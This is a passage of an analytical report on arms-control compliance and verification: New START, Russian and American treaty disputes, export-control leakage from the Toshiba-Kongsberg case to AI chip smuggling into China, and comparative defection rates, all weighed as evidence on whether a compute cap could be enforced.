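New START replaced both agreements in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, for example to check whether a missile carried the declared number of warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service, both sides used their full quota every year. They had carried out roughly 320 inspections when the pandemic halted them in March 2020. The two governments had also exchanged more than 19,700 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

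Both sides met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline, and the State Department consistently found Russia in compliance while inspections were running. Russia was less willing to confirm American compliance, because it objected to how the United States had converted some of its launchers and bombers so that they no longer counted.

The dispute over New START began in 2022, when Russia refused to let the United States resume inspections. In January 2023 the State Department announced that it could no longer certify Russia as compliant. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine, but his government promised to respect the limits on warheads and missiles. The United States rejected the suspension as legally invalid. Russia did all of this openly, so there was no detection lag.

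The limits apparently held for at least a while without inspections. A senior State Department official later said American intelligence had confirmed that Russia was still within them at the end of 2023, though with less confidence than inspections would have given. This is some evidence that Russia wanted to avoid a new arms race, even if it did not want inspectors. But satellites can watch large missiles and submarines like these, and Russia would have needed years to build many more of them. It could have added stored warheads to existing missiles faster and less visibly.

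New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no new treaty ready to replace it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep observing the limits if the United States did the same. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. Six days later, Russian officials said they would respect the old limits as long as Washington did. Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal as key obstacles to an extension.

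### An American report card and Russian complaints

Ford reviewed the American compliance reports from 1984 to 2020 and grouped the findings about Moscow by subject. He found that Russia had consistently complied since the Cold War in only one area, long-range nuclear weapons. He considered its record ambiguous on missile exports and on an agreement to dispose of plutonium. He found problems in more areas: the INF Treaty, chemical and biological weapons, conventional forces in Europe, nuclear testing, and a promise made in the early 1990s to eliminate certain short-range nuclear weapons.

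Ford believes that Moscow cheats more when relations with Washington are bad, which is when arms control matters most. This broadly fits the record, since Soviet compliance improved in the late 1980s and problems multiplied again from the mid-2000s. But hostility cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia was violating the INF Treaty while it was complying with New START. New START had inspections and Russia valued its limits, whereas the INF inspections had ended and Russia wanted to be rid of the ban. Two treaties are too few to show which difference mattered more.

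The report card also has the weaknesses of its sources. Ford wrote it as an official of a government that had just left the INF Treaty and was about to leave another agreement with Russia. Some early accusations were wrong. In the 1980s American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons above an agreed size, but joint experiments with Soviet scientists later showed that it had not been cheating. The 1984 report also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons, a charge that included the unsubstantiated "yellow rain" allegation.

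Russia has complaints of its own:

| Russian complaint | Treaty | American position |
|---|---|---|
| New early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain | ABM | Modernised versions of radars that the treaty allowed |
| Target missiles of banned range in missile defence tests | INF | No violation |
| Armed drones that resemble cruise missiles | INF | No violation |
| Missile defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles | INF | No violation |
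| Incomplete conversion of launchers and bombers | New START | The United States complied |

Some of these complaints deserve to be taken seriously. Podvig and Woolf think the one about the radars had some technical merit. The launchers in Romania are the same kind that American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, so Russia had an obvious reason to worry. Russia had also complained about the target missiles and drones by 2001, long before the dispute over the 9M729, so it did not invent those complaints as a reply.

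No neutral body has ruled on either side's complaints. On the public evidence, the case against Moscow is stronger, since the Soviet government admitted the violation at Krasnoyarsk and several NATO governments examined the evidence on the 9M729. The Russian complaints mostly concern equipment the United States might have been able to use for a banned purpose, and none shows that it secretly built a banned weapon. The Soviet biological programme was a larger deception than anything in the table.

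Koch and colleagues studied four cases, all chosen because somebody had cheated, and conclude that authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat than democracies. That may be true, but such a sample cannot show how often authoritarian governments comply. One of the four cases is interwar Germany, which was already violating the Treaty of Versailles when it was a democracy.

### How the treaties ended

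The six treaties between Washington and Moscow that entered into force have a more complicated record than "the history of violations", which is how a Hoover Institution essay describes the history of arms control. The treaties include the Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

| Treaty | In force | Serious violation | Detection lag | How it ended |
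|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | None established | – | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | 1–2 years | U.S. withdrawal |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Russian 9M729 missile | Up to 5 years | U.S. withdrawal |
| START | 1994–2009 | None alleged by the U.S. | – | Expired |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | None alleged by the U.S. | – | New START replaced it |
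| New START | 2011–2026 | Russian refusal of inspections and data | None | Expired |

Three of the six treaties were seriously violated. All six ended by withdrawal, expiry or replacement. Only the INF Treaty lost its purpose through secret cheating, and it formally ended when the United States lawfully withdrew. That is one treaty in six, or 17%, but with so few treaties the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 64%.

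The six treaties add up to about 208 party-years if only Washington and Moscow are counted as parties. Counting the 9M729 as the only violation gives a defection rate of 0.5% a year, and adding Krasnoyarsk would double it to 1%. Both violations were Moscow's, so Moscow's own rate is twice as high and Washington's is zero.

The three naval treaties follow the same pattern. Japan withdrew from the first, the second expired on schedule, and the Second World War ended the third. Parties may have built some overweight ships, but secret cheating did not end any of the three treaties. Of all nine treaties, five expired or were replaced, three ended by withdrawal and one ended because of war. Only the INF Treaty lost its purpose through secret cheating, and it is also one of the three that ended by withdrawal.

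Expiry was common partly because many of the treaties had fixed terms. The two U.S.–Soviet treaties of unlimited duration, on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles, both ended through withdrawal. Russia or the United States also withdrew from two wider European agreements of unlimited duration. Russia openly stopped applying the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, in 2020. It blamed Russian restrictions on flights over places such as Kaliningrad. Russia announced a few months later that it would leave too.

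The six treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted about 17 years on average. If the compute cap had a fixed term, its members would have to agree to renew it, perhaps when relations were worse than at signing. If it had no end date, it would last only until one of its most important members left.

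## Export controls: from Cold War machine tools to AI chips

The treaties discussed so far bound the states whose weapons they limited. Under export controls, supplier governments agree to keep certain goods from a target country, which has promised nothing. When a Chinese company obtains a banned American chip, therefore, China breaks no agreement. The violators are mostly firms and middlemen, who break the supplier country's law.

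Leakage, the share of a controlled good that reaches forbidden buyers despite the controls, is therefore a more useful measure than the number of defectors. Comparing the smuggled goods with the world's supply shows how well suppliers guard them, while comparing them with the target country's stock shows how much the buyer gains when suppliers fail. Suppose the world has 1,000 chips and the target country has 90 of them, including 30 that its companies smuggled in. The smuggled chips are only 3% of the world's supply but 33% of the target's stock.

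Governments also use export controls to delay a country's progress, since a determined country may eventually learn to make the forbidden item itself. Controls can cause a long delay even when some goods get through, but they achieve little, however well enforced, if the target already has a good substitute.

### Four milling machines for a Leningrad shipyard

The main Western export control system of the Cold War was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which operated in Paris from 1950 to 1994. Its members, eventually 17, were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of goods that the Soviet bloc should not get, and any member could block an exception. CoCom had no treaty, no inspectors and no penalties of its own. Each government licensed its own exporters and decided whether to punish violations.

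In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for about $17 million. Each had nine axes of movement and could shape large ship propellers precisely enough to make them run quietly. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the control computers. The export papers described simpler equipment that CoCom's rules allowed. The machines began arriving at a Leningrad shipyard in late 1982.

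Neither government noticed. In December 1985 an employee of the Japanese trading company that had helped arrange the sale wrote to CoCom about it. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. American officials kept pressing, and Japanese police made arrests in 1987, more than four years after the first delivery.

A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen (about $16,000), roughly a thousandth of the contract's value, and gave two of its managers suspended sentences. The commercial and political consequences were much heavier. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. In 1988 the U.S. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred their parent companies from most U.S. government contracts for the same period.

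The damage is still disputed. American critics of the sale said the Navy would have to spend tens of billions of dollars to regain its ability to track Soviet submarines. But those submarines had begun to get quieter in the late 1970s, before any of the machines arrived. John Walker, a Soviet spy in the U.S. Navy, also probably alerted the Soviet Union to how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Norwegian police found that other European firms had sold the Soviet Union similar machine tools in the 1970s. The sale probably helped the Soviet navy, but it may only have sped up an improvement already under way.

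The share of output that leaked is a poor measure in this case, because four machines were a negligible share of Western output but may have been all the shipyard needed. Quantity matters much more for AI chips, because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and built a network of foreign suppliers for the country's bomb programme. From about 1987 the network also sold to other countries, and its known customers were Iran, North Korea and Libya.

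The network supplied drawings, sample centrifuges and parts. Libya's order was the most ambitious. It included components for about 10,000 centrifuges, uranium in the form centrifuges use, and a bomb design. Khan's associates worked through companies in Europe, Dubai, South Africa, Turkey and Malaysia. The sales continued for about 16 years, until the United States and its partners intercepted a shipment bound for Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him, but he remained under house arrest until 2009. Courts in several countries convicted some of his associates, but few spent long in prison.

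The main rules on nuclear exports came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which governments formed after India's nuclear test in 1974. Members agreed on lists of equipment they would export only under certain conditions. Pakistan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the group, so A. Q. Khan's network could make or forward parts there with little scrutiny. The network also bought from firms inside member states, whose licensing officers could not easily tell that an ordinary-looking component was for a centrifuge. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to control such exports, though many poorer governments lacked the staff to do it well.

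Pakistan had joined neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the suppliers' group, so the sales did not put it in breach of either. Its government said Khan had acted alone. Many outsiders doubt this because he ran a state laboratory and some of the cargo was hard to move without official help.

Even so, buying parts did not give every customer a working plant. Libya paid tens of millions of dollars and still had most of its equipment in crates when it gave up its program. Designs are harder to contain than parts, because buyers can copy them and inspectors can never be sure they have collected every copy.

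### American controls on AI chips

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers most American export controls, issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded by designing slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China. The bureau banned those too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another, the H20.

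American policy has since changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20, and in July it relented, after which China restricted H20 imports itself. In December 2025 the United States decided to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review of licence applications. One condition published in the Federal Register is that shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive. These changes affect any measure of leakage, because an H20 shipped to China without a licence was legal in March 2025 but contraband in May.

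### Estimates of how many chips reached China

No government publishes a count of smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023).

Less than two years later, the same researchers published a far higher estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). They estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They modelled two smuggling routes, using factors such as the number of Chinese vendors and how many chips each sold in a year. They drew on reports by six news outlets and also found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips, though some were probably fake. Their range was therefore wide, from 10,000 chips to several hundred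 thousand.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is more detailed and covers smuggling through the end of 2025. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a leading chip of 2023) that would provide the same computing power. Epoch made two calculations that should agree if both are right, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China.

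For the supply side, Epoch added up the quantities in public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and reached about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to about 530,000 to account for undetected smuggling. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of vendors by their likely sales and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a vendor, reaching about 700,000. Vendors are fairly visible because selling these chips is legal in China. Combining the two calculations produced a median of 660,000 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

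| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Share of China's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 10% of the training capacity it acquired that year (1–40%) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | About 16% |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About a third |

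ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria based the newsletter's smuggling estimate on the CNAS figure, so it does not independently confirm that figure. The 16% is his estimate divided by the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a total that includes chips Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Epoch's share is higher partly because it excludes those chips. By Epoch's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so smuggling could account for a fifth to nearly three-fifths of the chips in the country. The same 660,000 H100-equivalents are only about 3% of the world's AI computing power.

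The weakest part of Epoch's supply-side calculation is the detection rate. It assumes that journalists and authorities have found about 25% of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. The central figure draws partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The resulting estimate is eight times as large at a 10% detection rate as at 80%. Another weakness is that two unsettled cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the list of allegations.

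Trade statistics can point to smuggling even when no smugglers have been identified. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and many servers contain no restricted chips. But *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calculates that servers arriving in China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

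Nanos and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, estimate that at least $11 billion of this trade took place in 2026 alone. They also say, based on data that is largely private, that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That would probably be more than a million H100-equivalents, towards the top of Epoch's range, although it includes chips that arrived after Epoch's count ended. Smuggling therefore seems to have continued on a large scale in 2026. The firm sells its data to investors and the industry, and outsiders cannot check its private data.

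### Why the controls leaked

American chips were worth smuggling. According to Grunewald and Fist, in mid-2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training AI as the best one China could legally import, and two to three times as good as the best Chinese chip. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

Enforcement was weak by comparison. The Bureau of Industry and Security had $55 million to enforce all its export controls in 2024, less than smugglers probably earned from three reported deals. One American officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Setting up a front company in a third country takes days, but exposing one can take years. American law also gave sellers a reason not to check their buyers too closely, since criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations.

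Some Chinese companies got computing power without smuggling, by renting banned chips in foreign data centres. This was generally allowed until November 2026, as long as the owner was not Chinese. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A strict leakage figure leaves out the rented chips because no banned export took place, but they can train the same models.

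### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

The first American prosecutions were small compared with the estimates. Three cases that became public in 2025 involved roughly 400, 1,600 and 1,800 chips. In a much larger case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in March 2026 over the diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion. According to Epoch AI, the indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of them went to China, all from April and May 2025, and that more than half of all the servers in the scheme went there. A contractor tied to Super Micro pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Holloway 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case*).

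Other cases followed. On 1 October, the Justice Department announced charges against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). In Singapore, the head of the cloud company Aperia has pleaded not guilty to charges over an alleged smuggling operation.

Megaspeed, also based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell whether chips have leaked. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion, and rented computing power to Chinese companies. At the U.S. government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, but gave no number. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Depending on which account is right, the share of its chips that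 leaked could be anywhere from almost none to 37%.

Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025. Bloomberg found that chips kept arriving afterwards, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Justice Department published *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) the same day. None of these charges has yet been tested at trial.

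Prosecutors filed the Super Micro charges less than a year after the shipments of April and May 2025, whereas the median lag for the secret nuclear programmes was 11 years. But a prosecution does not recover the chips, and a chip loses much of its value within a few years, so even a short lag can cover most of its useful life.

### The Senate hearing and the November rule

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China.

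In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China. Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which raised doubts about how independently Nvidia had vetted one of its largest customers in the region.

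The testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but not how much. It is credible mainly because Huang had a commercial interest in denying the smuggling.

By then the U.S. government had tightened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on 15 November that took effect four days later. Data centres now need a licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist.

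The new rule also relies on foreign customs services. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Their value equals about 0.4% of the $3.2 billion gap in the trade figures for the previous two years.

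Better enforcement could greatly widen the American lead over China in computing power. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, projects that without tougher enforcement, the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 would be six times the total available to Chinese firms. It would be twelve times as large if the United States stopped smuggling, restricted remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between strict controls and deal-making with China.

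### Leakage and a limit on hardware

These ratios imply a rough delay. If smuggling supplies a third of the chips in China, then without it China would have two-thirds of its present total. If that total triples every year, China would make up the difference in log 1.5 ÷ log 3 = 0.37 years, or about four and a half months. Halving China's computing power, as in Rhodium's strict scenario, would set it back about seven and a half months. If the total only doubled every year, the delays would be seven months and one year. The calculation assumes that China's other supplies stay the same, though a country that cannot smuggle has more reason to build its own factories. It also measures only chips, not the quality of the resulting AI systems.

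A limit on hardware can thus keep a country behind even if the country still gets some chips. The bigger problem for the compute cap is that many chips are already missing from official records. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, compares an estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. They are scattered among many owners, so nobody could use all of them for one training run. But if a government gathered a tenth of Epoch's 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place and ran them for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, around ten times the usual estimate for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. A hidden stock of that size would undermine a cap set far below that level, but not one set well above it.

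This evidence does not give a rate of treaty defection, because it measures smuggled chips rather than broken agreements, and China never agreed to the export controls. Its government has had little reason to stop the trade, since Chinese companies benefit from it. Under the compute cap, China would have promised to police its own companies, and smuggling might fall sharply if it made a serious effort to do so. If it wanted to cheat, however, it could use the existing smuggling routes with state money and secrecy. The estimated third is therefore weak evidence of whether China would keep an agreement, but it does show that a party that decided to break one could probably obtain chips outside the agreed records.

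## What the five records show side by side

The table brings together the main figures from the five records, with ranges where the evidence supports more than one count.

| Record | Parties | Known defectors | Share of all parties | Share of capable parties | Verification | Detection lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (NPT) | 182, without the five nuclear powers | 9 (strict count 5) | 4.9% (2.7%) | 11–22% | Inspections, weak on secret sites until 1997 | Median 11 years | One defector built a bomb |
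| Biological | 186 | 3 (6 with all U.S. suspicions) | 1.6% (3.2%) | 20–40% | None | Median 13 years | Soviet breach lasted at least 17 years |
| Chemical | 193 | 3 (range 2–6) | 1.6% (1.0–3.1%) | 20–38% | Inspections of declared sites | 1–20 years | Parties destroyed declared stocks, but a few kept hidden weapons |
| U.S.–Moscow arms limits | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% | Satellites, later also inspections | 1–5 years | Cheating defeated one treaty in six |
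| Export controls | – | – | – | – | Licences and customs checks | Under 1 to 16 years | Smuggling may supply a third of China's AI computing power |

"Capable" covers different groups in different rows, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. It means states with reactors or known weapons programmes for nuclear weapons, the five great powers for biological weapons, and states that declared stockpiles or production plants for chemical weapons. The yearly rates for capable parties are closer together, from about 0.4% to 1.5%.

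Across the four treaty rows combined, between 9 of 51 and 14 of 56 capable parties defected, or 18% to 25%. These cases are not independent, since the main counts add up to 16 defections by only 11 states. Moscow defected from three agreements, and Iraq, Libya and Syria from two each. A government's record under other treaties may therefore be a better guide to its behavior than the average is, although Moscow also kept within the limits of START and New START.

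Export controls do not belong in this average because China never agreed to them, and because the estimate of a third is a share of chips, while the figures in the other rows are shares of governments.

### Means and motive

Capable parties defected from the NPT about two to four times as often as members in general. For the biological and chemical weapons agreements, the ratio is at least twelve. All members of the compute cap would be capable parties, so the higher rates are the relevant ones.

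States with rivals and the means to cheat do not always cheat, however. Washington and Moscow could both have built more long-range nuclear weapons than their treaties allowed, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) notes that neither is widely thought to have kept forces far above the limits. Those limits left each side with more than a thousand warheads, so complying did little to reduce their security. The INF Treaty was more restrictive, because it banned a whole class of missiles, and Russia broke it. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that a compute cap would be easier to keep if it let its members do most of what they wanted.

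Some defectors would also not appear on a list of capable states. Libya and Syria were not among the 44 states with reactors that the nuclear test ban treaty names, but both sought a bomb. Libya bought much of what it could not make.

### What inspections achieve

The largest secret violation in the table, the Soviet biological weapons programme, took place under the Biological Weapons Convention, the only one of the three global treaties that has no inspectors. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification provisions of 31 agreements out of 100, based on factors such as how many checks a treaty provides for, how far inspectors can go and whether a party can delay or refuse an inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, compared with 59 for START, 57 for New START and 54 for the INF Treaty.

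The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the scores describe a treaty's design, which can differ from how it is later carried out. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, seven years before Russia began testing the missile it had agreed not to build. The treaty's score of 54 is therefore a poor measure of how closely anyone was checking when the cheating began.

Baker looked instead at how well verification had worked in three kinds of nuclear agreement. In each, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors did:

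| Type of agreement | Strongest system | Record of weaker systems |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on acquiring nuclear weapons | IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Safeguards alone missed secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| U.S.–Moscow arms limits | Inspections and data exchanges under INF, START and New START | Several accusations, many of them ambiguous |
| Bans on nuclear tests | About 300 sensors around the world | Possible secret test in 1979 |

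This is encouraging, but the strongest systems have faced few hard tests. Baker knows of no state under the Additional Protocol that tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear material. Iran did carry out some undeclared nuclear work under the protocol. Inspectors found uranium particles at three Iranian sites, but Iran's limited cooperation kept them from learning the details. The IAEA also takes a long time to clear even ordinary members. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force had undeclared nuclear activities.

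The other two systems have weaknesses too. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty 26 years after it took effect, but only about six years after the first missile tests, and Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. The sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But according to the Congressional Research Service, annual American reports have raised concerns about Russia's compliance with a moratorium on testing. The absence of a clear violation therefore may not mean that nobody cheated.

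Baker's review cites a count of seven NPT members that sought a bomb, instead of the table's nine, because that count leaves out Romania and Taiwan. Using it would lower the rate from 4.9% to 3.8%. Baker also finds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. States that cheated did so elsewhere, which suggests that inspections deterred cheating at the sites they covered and pushed it towards places that inspectors could not visit.

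In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology. They conclude that verification is essential, and the Biological Weapons Convention's failure to detect the Soviet biological weapons programme supports this. But they describe suspected or confirmed non-compliance under all five, with or without inspectors, and an Iranian opposition group exposed the programme in their nuclear example. The comparison shows that inspections do not prevent all cheating, but one example from each arrangement can't show how much cheating inspections prevent.

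Inspectors are also not always necessary. The ABM Treaty had none, yet American satellites found the radar at Krasnoyarsk within about two years because it was too big to hide. Iraq's nuclear programme stayed hidden for 11 years despite inspections. A treaty that limits large, visible objects can work with less inspection than one that limits laboratory work.

### What the larger datasets measure

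The table covers few agreements, so it is worth comparing with larger collections. One is the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, a project at Uppsala University that records arms control agreements, their members and withdrawals. Wan, Tefera and colleagues used it in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight. Agreements at the highest level give inspectors access. At the next level, states only report on themselves, and at the one below that, parties can only raise concerns. Nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

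These figures describe what agreements provide for, not whether states kept them. An agreement without oversight may have a perfect record, or its members may have cheated without anyone noticing. Classifying each agreement separately can also make oversight look weaker than it was. For example, inspections under START covered many of the weapons that the Moscow Treaty limited. The 40% figure counts a minor regional accord as much as the NPT, so it doesn't measure what share of the world's restricted weapons are unmonitored.

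Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* provides a dataset of every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with the dates on which each was signed and took effect, if it ever did. The dataset is useful for studying how many proposals become binding agreements, but it can't be used to calculate a rate of cheating because these dates don't show what states did afterwards.

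*Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Leiden University, does judge outcomes. It examines agreements between European rivals since 1918 that limited non-nuclear forces, such as warships, tanks and troops. Of 37 agreements, 18 succeeded, 10 failed, 4 had mixed results, and events overtook the other 5.

About half of the agreements therefore succeeded, but Lippert's definition of success depends mainly on how long an agreement lasted and whether its parties went to war. The 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia counts as a success because fighting did not resume, although Lippert notes that Russia violated several of its terms. Lippert believes Germany respected the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, but classes it as a failure because the two countries were soon at war. Germany's compliance is itself doubtful, because the *Bismarck* was heavier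 than Germany had declared.

Lippert also looked for combinations of features associated with success or failure across 22 agreements. One combination associated with failure was a great-power rivalry, limits on national forces, no demilitarised zone and no strong outside body to run the agreement. The London naval treaties, the Anglo-German agreement, the INF Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe all had these features, and a compute cap that the United States and China policed themselves would have them too.

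This finding is weaker than it looks. It depends on four cases, since Lippert counts the London treaties as one. Two of the four count as failures because the Second World War broke out. Lippert scores the INF Treaty 0.6 out of 1 for success in the main analysis but 0 in an appendix. START and New START had much the same features, and both sides met their limits, but Lippert leaves them out of the thesis because they covered nuclear weapons.

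In a smaller set of 19 agreements, Lippert found almost no relationship between success and how much authority the parties gave to an outside body (a correlation of 0.12). Other states' involvement looked more important, because eight of the nine successful agreements had it. These states may have signed the agreement or helped carry it out, which could make cheating more damaging diplomatically. But other states may also prefer to support agreements that are already likely to last.

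### Who faces consequences

What happens after a violation depends largely on how serious it is and who committed it. Governments usually deal with small breaches through consultation, even when the treaty allows something stronger. The IAEA's Board did not call South Korea's undeclared nuclear research "non-compliance". When the United States and Russia missed their deadlines for destroying chemical weapons, the other parties settled for closer reporting. Large breaches are more likely to lead to the steps a treaty prescribes, as in 1991, when the Board reported Iraq to the UN Security Council.

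The violator's identity affects the response to breaches of any size. The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves and their allies. The Council never punished the Soviet Union for its biological weapons, and Russia blocked the renewal of the investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. South Korea's case is harder to interpret because its research was small and it is an American ally.

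Pressure sometimes works on great powers. Moscow demolished the Krasnoyarsk radar partly because it wanted new arms treaties, though a great power that wants nothing from its accusers has less reason to give in. Great powers also cannot always protect other states. Russia and China let the Security Council impose sanctions on Iran in 2006, and Syria lost its voting rights in the chemical weapons organisation, where Russia has no veto.

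Finding violations quickly does not guarantee a response either. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 were supposed to stop the fighting in eastern Ukraine, and more than a thousand monitoring staff watched the ceasefire and published regular reports. Lippert cites at least 1.4 million violations between 2015 and 2019. The monitors had no power to stop them, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

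If the United States or China broke the compute cap, the Security Council could do little. The main threat against the violator would be that the other country would start training above the limit too. This would punish the violator but also end the restraint the agreement was meant to secure.

### Leaving openly

Good verification does not keep parties from leaving an agreement. START, New START, the INF Treaty and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal have the four highest scores in *Trust but Quantify*. The first two expired, and the United States withdrew from the other two.

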